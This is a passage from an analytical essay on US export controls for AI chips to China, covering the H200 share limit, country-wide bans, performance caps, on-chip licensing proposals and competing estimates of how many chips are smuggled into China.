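These arrangements were never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had been due to start complying with most of it that month. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and allied governments had protested about its impact. The rule stayed on the books for another year and a half, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access, but kept the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The quotas and shares are therefore good evidence of what information BIS thought it needed, but they provide no evidence of whether companies would have reported it accurately.

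### How many H200s may go to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again set a limit on shares when it agreed to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in total processing performance (TPP), may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The US amount covers shipments from the product's first commercial sale in the country to the date of the licence application.

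The exporter itself must tell BIS how many units have gone to US customers and supply evidence that exports will stay within the limit. BIS says it will routinely check such statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Independent US laboratories must also review every shipment before it leaves the country, but they do so to confirm the chips' performance, usually from a sample, and the rule gives them no role in checking the total.

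The Chinese side of the ratio is fairly easy to count. The more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States, so each licensed chip has to pass through US territory, where officials can record it. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, as the country quotas did.

The US count is less certain, because Nvidia can only estimate where the chips it sells to server makers end up. If it counted 100,000 H200s as American when they had ended up elsewhere, the limit for China would rise by 50,000. A distributor applying for a licence would find the US count even harder to estimate, because it would need to know about other companies' sales.

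Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s. If the 50% limit determines that figure, US customers must have received nearly two million. But those are cumulative sales, and Tang and Tran note that US data centers are already retiring H200s. If they had retired half, about a million would remain in use in the United States, and China could lawfully have almost as many. BIS says it wants to prevent China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but a ratio of past sales of one product is a poor measure of the two countries' relative capabilities.

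The displacement problem also arises under this rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order, which BIS could check against order books and delivery dates. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for US users. To verify this, BIS would need to know what the foundries would have made without the Chinese orders, which it cannot learn from counting chips.

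Tang and Tran argue that the H200 terms will be hard to audit once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies. This is a serious objection to the conditions on who may use the chips, but a much weaker one to the 50% limit, because an H200 counts towards that limit wherever in China it goes.

According to Tang and Tran, the Chinese government has set its own "70:30" ratio, approving some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also purchases a minimum amount of Chinese ones. Regulators can apply the ratio to a buyer's purchases without knowing how many chips the buyer already has. The ratio may also leave Chinese companies with far fewer H200s than the US limit set by BIS would allow.

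## Country-wide chip bans and limits built into chips

Since October 2022 the United States has withheld its best AI chips from China without tracking what Chinese companies compute. Some researchers would go further and build restrictions into the chips, which would apply to any owner. These two approaches are the best reasons to doubt that a government needs much visibility before it can restrict compute.

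### The ban on sales to China

To apply the ban, an exporter needs to know a chip's performance, its destination and, since November 2023, whether the buyer has a Chinese parent company. It doesn't need to know what the buyer would train. Until BIS relaxed its policy on some chips in January 2026, the same restrictions applied to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory.

Chip sellers do most of the work of applying a country-wide ban, and they have strong reasons to do it. Nvidia is a listed company whose accounts show how much it earns in China, so it could hardly ignore the ban for long. It complied by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, and BIS responded by changing the limits.

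The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached two limits, one on arithmetic performance and one on the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, reached both. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia's replacements, the A800 and H800, had roughly the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so slower links no longer exempted a chip. Exporters also had to notify BIS about certain chips just below the new limits, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic performance of an H100. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 2,400, half the main threshold.

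In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, which froze Nvidia's orders. Blablová and Rahman (2025) write in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant it licences, but ChinaTalk's count of H20 sales stops in April.

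ChinaTalk used data from Epoch AI to estimate how many of these chips China bought legally:

| Nvidia chip | Period of legal sales | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

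The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip all over the world. The later chips were for China only.

China bought about as much computing power from Nvidia each year after the stricter limits of October 2023 as before them. It bought about 155,000 H100e in the year of the A800 and H800, and about 150,000 a year during the year and a half of the H20. Meanwhile, the world market grew very fast. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide sales have been doubling every nine months, which would quadruple them in eighteen months. BIS kept China's legal purchases roughly steady during this growth by reading data sheets and refusing licences.

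### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate of all the compute available to China is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Foreign chips that China bought legally account for about 460,000 of this, and smuggled chips for about 450,000. Chinese companies made another 900,000 or so. The largest part, about a million, is chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely.

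Epoch AI estimates the total from the world's leading chip designers at about 20 million H100e. China therefore has access to about 14% of that total, or between 9% and 24% if the range is right. Foreign chips physically inside China, which are the chips the ban is meant to limit, make up less than 5%.

Two other figures give the total some support. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated the computing needed to train and serve China's models and reached nearly the same number. The two authors say they compared notes only after finishing. A reader also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. It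 also warns that H100e understates the H20, whose fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 for serving models.

China would probably have much more compute if there had never been a ban. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 language models from China released between 2017 and 2024, and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Chinese buyers also bought 1.5 million H20s, which they would have been unlikely to do if they could have bought H100s on similar terms. If they had been free to buy H100s but could have afforded only half as many chips, they would have about 750,000 H100e instead of 224,000, and ChinaTalk's total would be nearly a fifth higher.

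That calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has observed a China without the ban. Companies that could buy H100s at home might have rented fewer abroad and bought fewer chips from Huawei, which would make the net gain smaller. But they might also have built much larger data centers if they had been sure of their supply. American companies would have spent heavily on chips whatever Washington did about China, so some of the gap between the two countries is unrelated to export controls. Part of China's difficulty in making its own chips comes from separate controls on chipmaking equipment. The 14% share doesn't measure how much each of these factors contributed.

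### Chips that Beijing kept out

The Chinese government has also been limiting supply, which makes the effect of the US ban even harder to isolate. In January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider licences for the H200, Chinese customs officers were told to block the chip, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

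Larger shipments followed, but most stopped at the border. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, in a story AsiaOne republished as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of these chips must have arrived in under four months.

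An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to roughly 600,000 H100e. That is more than ChinaTalk's total for the foreign compute China had bought legally, which excludes the H200 orders. According to Morrison Foerster, US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so it counts these chips as already in China. Chinese companies may be able to use them in Hong Kong, since The Standard reports that regulators told them they could.

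The United States relaxed its restriction on the H200, but mainland China's supply rose by far less than the licences allowed. This is the closest thing to a test, for one chip, of what happens without the US ban. By 2026, the ban was not the only thing keeping H200s out of Chinese data centers, and perhaps not the main one.

The test is imperfect, however, because the ban may have influenced Beijing's policy. AsiaOne attributes the limits to concern about dependence on US technology, and the US gave Chinese buyers good reason for that concern when it blocked a chip in April and allowed it in July. Prices are also inconclusive. One person told Reuters that by the end of October an eight-card H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US still controls, cost more than 20 million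 yuan. Both prices suggest that chips were scarce, but Beijing's own limits caused much of the H200 scarcity.

### Harmless buyers and Chinese chipmakers

A ban on a whole country restricts many people who pose no danger, and BIS has tried to spare some of them. The October 2023 rule exempted certain chips for consumer applications, and exporters can apply that exemption by looking at the product. The H200 policy instead allows sales to approved buyers and is meant to exclude military ones, which requires much more information. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can get that information, since China deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military work.

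The ban also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was about 90% before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that it had fallen to 50%, though he had an interest in making the controls look self-defeating. If the ban is speeding up the development of China's chip industry, it may eventually leave the United States with less control over China's compute than it had before.

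But the ban explains only part of this. In its 2017 AI development plan, Beijing had already named hardware as a weak point, and it has been subsidizing chipmakers heavily. Tang and Tran find no sign that permitting H200 sales has changed its course. China has also been slow to replace foreign chips with its own. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia GPUs entered China legally. Blablová and Rahman found that the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented, and that fewer than half the chips from the main Chinese production lines worked. They expected China to remain at least a generation behind in hardware unless the export controls eroded.

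Another objection is that chips matter less than the ban's supporters think. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can also improve models with better algorithms, and that the controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its US competitors. This is good evidence that a ban can't keep a country from building advanced AI, but the ban may still have an effect. DeepSeek might have done better with more chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

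Chatham House suggests adding limits based on the compute used for training, restrictions on who may send which queries to a model, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. All of these would require a government to know much more about users than the chip ban does.

### False destinations and hidden owners

A seller needs little information to apply the ban, but that information has to be accurate. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that works from trade records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. An exporter who checked only the first delivery address would have found nothing wrong. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which is small for this market, but C4ADS considers that figure almost certainly an undercount.

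The same investigation describes Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, sellers would have needed a licence to supply it even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. Applying the ban to such a company requires tracing its ownership, which a chip's data sheet doesn't show. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently thought that some exporters had misunderstood this part of the ban. In May 2026, two and a half years after introducing it, the agency clarified it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

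In the largest known failure of the controls, TSMC made chips for the Chinese company Sophgo, and engineers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found that its main component matched those chips. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million of these dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. TSMC reported the matter, stopped supplying Sophgo and maintains that it followed the rules.

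ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has produced 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one such die, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use two. The shipments from Taiwan would have been enough to supply all 1.9 million dies in these chips. Some dies must have been faulty or gone unused, and a Chinese factory also makes them. Even so, a good part of the compute that ChinaTalk classes as homegrown may have come from a foreign factory that didn't know who its customer was.

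### Licences for five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the agency's licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers companies that pass chips on within these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

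BIS has published little to justify its choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article in a small online outlet, points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion. Of the three countries in C4ADS's sample, only Malaysia is on the list. (The rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, so exporters may need a licence for countries outside the five.) BIS may have better evidence that it can't disclose. But it put the rule into force without asking for comments first (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so the companies affected had no chance to challenge the selection beforehand.

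A broader restriction can make up for not knowing which buyers are fronts, but it also blocks legitimate buyers. Suppose Malaysia has 100 buyers of AI chips, five of which are fronts for Chinese companies, and BIS doesn't know which five. Refusing all 100 applications would stop the fronts but also deny chips to 95 honest companies. If BIS instead approves every application with the right documents, the fronts will supply them and get chips too. Between these extremes, how well the licence requirement works depends on how well BIS can tell the fronts from the honest companies.

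So a licence requirement can replace knowledge about buyers only to the extent that BIS is willing to refuse honest ones. Otherwise, it is a way to get that knowledge. Its advantages are that every buyer has to apply, and that BIS can ask questions before the chips leave instead of searching for them afterwards. But BIS then has to read and check applications from buyers who previously needed no licence.

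The exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries keeps down the number of applications. In return, BIS gets monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption probably covers much of the trade, since the five companies that provide over half of Nvidia's recent data-center revenue are all American.

The location of a company's headquarters is easy to check but only roughly indicates who will use the chips. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Chips for Oracle would fall under the exemption, so BIS must rely on the rule's separate remote-access provision to control how ByteDance uses them. A Malaysian cloud company with only Malaysian customers, however, has to apply for a licence that its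 American competitor does not need.

BIS is also trying to get other governments to do some of the monitoring. It warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter export controls. Malaysian officials can visit a warehouse in Johor much more easily than American officials can, but they may not want to, because the data centers bring in investment and the controls serve American interests.

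### Caps on what a chip can do

The chips that Nvidia designed for China already have limits built into them. An H20 is slow at arithmetic regardless of where it is or who buys it, so the limit holds even if nobody tracks the chip.

But a cap on each chip doesn't limit how many chips a customer buys. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s, and between six and seven H20s can do as much arithmetic as one H100. More recently, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, another less powerful product that complies with the controls. Their combined sticker price is more than $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. A customer who uses many weak chips pays more for electricity and has to split the work into more pieces. The cap therefore makes a given amount of compute more expensive, but the government would have to count the chips to limit the total.

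Regulators also have to know which features of a chip to limit. The 2023 rule closed the gap that had let through the A800 and H800, but it did not limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory. BIS will have to keep up with changes in how developers run AI models.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more selective cap, which would let a group of chips run models but make it very hard for the group to join a large training run. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. This might work because training needs to move much more data than running a model does. Chips training a model together have to share corrections to the model's internal numbers after each step. For a model with 100 billion of these numbers, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of one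 megabyte per second would take more than two days, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens (word fragments) of text per second, at four bytes per token.

A group of 128 H100s cut off in this way would need more than twelve years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. It could still modify an existing model, and developers are finding ways to train across slow connections by exchanging less data. Scher and Thiergart think the method would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. However, inspectors would have to know where the chips were, have physical access to them, and keep monitoring them, since an owner could otherwise add another cable. They wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing.

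### Chips that need permission to run

On-chip licensing would let a government withdraw permission to use a chip after its sale. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a short message with a digital signature that only the licensing authority could produce. Each licence would cover one chip for a fixed time or number of operations. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner obtained another.

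A smuggled H100 works until somebody discovers it or it breaks, but a smuggled chip that needed a monthly licence would stop working at the end of the month, even if nobody had found it. To keep using it, its owner would have to apply to the authority, much as researchers apply for time on a public supercomputer, and the authority would learn something from each application.

The mechanism would enforce the authority's decisions efficiently, but the authority would still need other information to decide well which licences to renew. A front company in Malaysia could apply on behalf of a chip that was in Shenzhen, and its application would look like any other unless the authority could check the chip's location. Even if the authority refused renewals only for stolen chips, it would need to know about the thefts. Only the crudest use of the system would require no knowledge of owners. In an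 emergency, the authority could stop renewing all licences, which would stop every chip, including those in hospitals.

It also wouldn't apply to chips that people already own. Scher and Thiergart discuss a related design in which a secure processor beside the AI chip controls, for instance, which other chips the AI chip may connect to. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But somebody would have to find those chips first, and the owners of smuggled ones are unlikely to bring them in to be modified.

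Security researchers worry most about tampering. A chip's owner, who may be a government, can attack it in private for as long as necessary. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart regard the theft of these keys as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone with a chip's key could send false reports. Licensing would have the same weakness, and someone who stole the licensing authority's signing key could also issue licences to anyone.

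One proposed defense is an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The enclosure would have to distinguish an attack from a clumsy repair, or owners would lose expensive hardware by accident. The authority would also need to be sure that factories had installed the mechanism properly and that nobody had found a way around it. The owner of a compromised chip might run it indefinitely without applying for permission, and the authority would have no record that it was still in use. Occasional inspections could uncover this, but only if inspectors could locate the chip.

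Nvidia objects to any mechanism that would let someone else switch off a customer's chip. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw in the hardware and would invite attacks. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has since developed software that can show which country a chip is in, but stresses that the software can't disable the chip. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since customers will pay less for a machine that a foreign government can stop. The concern is still reasonable, because a fault at the licensing authority, or a successful attack on it, could halt thousands of data centers whose owners had done nothing wrong.

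The objection is much weaker against fixed limits, such as slow external links, which a buyer knows about in advance and nobody can change remotely. Licences fall somewhere in between, because they wouldn't need a remote off switch, but an authority could still shut down a chip by declining to renew its licence and waiting for it to expire.

Foreign buyers may respond by looking for chips without these features. Tang and Tran warn that stricter conditions on American hardware increase other countries' fears of espionage and give them a reason to rely on their own hardware. Huawei would have no reason to build an American licensing system into its Ascend chips. Chinese-made chips already provide about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate.

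## How many chips get past the bans

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute includes about 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips. Nobody has counted these chips. The figure comes from simulations, and two other groups have published estimates of the same kind. The groups all start from cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, or from sellers advertising banned chips in China, and then guess how many chips those sources miss. Many chips clearly get past the US ban, but the true total could easily be half or double the best estimate.

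### Two large cases

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of them went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that the defendants tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors checking whether the servers were still in Southeast Asia.

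One of the three defendants, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

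Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many servers reached China. The $510 million is only a fifth of the purchases. Prosecutors say the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went to China, but they don't give a total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling so far, therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived.

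The evidence about Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the obscure owners, is weaker. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but some may have been in warehouses or on their way to a data center, and the two counts may have used different methods. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

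US authorities have since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and they say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). An investigation is not a charge, and Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). A credible census would remove one of the largest unknowns in estimates of smuggling.

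### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged chip diversion to China from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e), make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. The other ten range from six chips to 10,000. A shipment of 1,776 H100s is the only case for which Epoch AI cites a plea deal as its reason for believing that the chips reached China.

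Epoch AI uses these cases to estimate all smuggling. It first lowers their total, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, by applying the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed and then assuming that reporting is about 80% accurate overall. It then scales the result up by dividing by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, for which its median is about 25%.

A rough calculation using the middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The smaller cases add 30,000, and 80% of the sum is about 153,000. If these chips are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, and gets a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

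### The detection rate

Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Suppose investigators had confirmed every detail of the known cases, and that these came to exactly 130,000 H100e. The total would still depend almost entirely on how much the investigators had missed:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Not yet detected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 163,000 | 33,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 | 87,000 |
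| 25% | 520,000 | 390,000 |
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 1,170,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The difference matters little in this example, because using 60% instead of 80% as the most optimistic rate only raises the low end of the estimate from 163,000 to 217,000 H100e. Uncertainty about low rates matters far more, since a fall from 25% to 10% adds 780,000 H100e.

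Nobody can directly measure the share of smuggled chips that is detected, because the total number smuggled is unknown. Epoch AI instead draws on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better analogies than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial deception. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also review old transactions and find shipments they missed.

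This is a sensible way to choose a number when there is no better one, but the number could still be badly wrong. A tax authority can audit people in its own country, but the smuggled chips are in China, where American investigators can do very little and where, Epoch AI notes, selling them is legal. On the other hand, few buyers can pay for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers, which may make the largest schemes easier to notice than ordinary tax evasion. Using the corporate fraud rate instead of the tax evasion rate would reduce the total in the example from 520,000 to about 390,000.

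A single detection rate may also be misleading if investigators find big schemes much more often than small ones. Suppose that big schemes smuggled 115,000 of the 130,000 known H100e and small ones smuggled the other 15,000, and that investigators find 80% of what big schemes smuggle but only 10% of what small ones do. The total would then be about 294,000 H100e, and small schemes would account for slightly more than half of it, compared with about 12% of the known amount.

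New cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million in AI servers to China, as Constantin reports. The following month, a Chinese national was charged over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, that is about 7,300 chips. At a fixed detection rate of 25%, every 10,000 chips that investigators newly confirm would add 40,000 to the estimated total. But investigators may just have become better at finding chips that the estimate already included, in which case the detection rate should go up and the total should stay the same.

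After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. This one prosecution raised the estimate by 30%, although no additional chips had reached China in the meantime.

### Counting sellers in China

Another method starts with the people who sell banned chips inside China. Grunewald and Fist (2025) used it in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank CNAS, to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into the country in 2024. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising such chips and had verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for H100s and H200s. They warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest deals are unlikely to appear in public.

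Grunewald and Fist settled on a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Those ranges imply a total for the year of anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap shows how quickly uncertainty grows when two guesses are multiplied. They also allowed a 20% chance that cloud companies in the region were diverting chips in bulk at the same time, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. Their median estimate was about 140,000 chips.

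The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption about how many chips each seller sells. Grunewald and Fist averaged the cases in the news and got only about 200 chips per seller per year, which they used as the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 chips, about a tenth of the median estimate. They chose higher numbers because journalists had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have avoided press coverage. These are good reasons, but they acknowledge that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, and that their method focuses more on how smuggling could succeed than on how it could fail.

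Their earlier work is another reason for caution. In October 2023 the same two researchers thought there was a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median for that year was eleven times that number. They had good reason to revise it, because reporters had found a much bigger trade than they had expected, but further reporting could change the estimate just as much.

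Epoch AI used this method for its second estimate. It kept the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when journalists reported less about the number of sellers. It also allowed for much larger sales between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one seller. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that reporters could find, and scaled up the result to cover the rest. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

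The two methods should give the same answer, since smuggled chips have to leave lawful supply chains and reach someone in China, and they roughly do. Epoch AI combined them, giving more weight to the alleged cases, and estimated a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI produced it by averaging random draws from the two simulations, so an extreme value from one was usually averaged with an ordinary value from the other. The narrowing is legitimate if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, but five of the twelve cases are on both lists. Those five are small. The bigger worry is that nobody knows how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China were also in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging also raised the median, because both simulations produce a few very high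 values.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The share of China's compute looks much larger than ChinaTalk's estimate of about a sixth, mainly because Epoch AI excludes the chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

The published estimates look as if they confirm each other (all figures are in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets):

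| | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates share data and assumptions. ChinaTalk based its 2024 figure on Grunewald and Fist's median of 140,000 chips, treated each chip as equal to an H100, and added its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI borrowed Grunewald and Fist's ranges for the number of sellers and the sales per seller. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both relied on the Supermicro indictment and the same Financial Times article, and all three estimates relied on the same few newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. If the typical seller moved far fewer chips than Grunewald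 and Fist assumed, all the figures for 2024 are too high.

The estimates differ more on which chips were smuggled than on how many. Through 2025, Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips, 23% more than the 378,000 it gets by adding the two earlier estimates. In computing power, its median is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. One Blackwell model, the B200, has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. Even an exact count of smuggled chips would therefore leave their total computing power uncertain unless the models were also known.

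### Trade and procurement records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on a detection rate. In a September 2026 analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An exporter in Malaysia may have good reason to hide banned chips from customs, but a Chinese importer has none if China doesn't forbid them. Epoch AI concludes that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

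If those servers had the same chip mix and prices as the ones in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, which would make it very hard to believe that smuggling was trivial. But the trade data don't show what was in the servers, and countries' trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods or recording shipments in transit. Adding these chips to the 282,000 H100e in the known cases could also count some of them twice.

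Records that name the chips are more reliable, but they cover very few. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the contracts to between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry, which is good evidence that the ban fails to keep chips from some of its main targets. The count is almost useless for estimating how many chips get past the ban in total, because it includes only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Even the 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced were worth only about half of one percent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case.

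The more certain figures cover fewer chips. The 56 chips appear in the buyers' own contracts. The 282,000 H100e come mostly from allegations, and no one has reported seeing most of the 660,000.

### How well the ban is working

The ban restricts China's supply even if the highest estimates are right. At 1.6 million H100e, smuggled chips would be about 8% of the world's AI compute. They also resell for as much as 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Many deals are for only a few hundred chips, while a large training cluster needs thousands. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, though Chinese engineers may be able to repair them.

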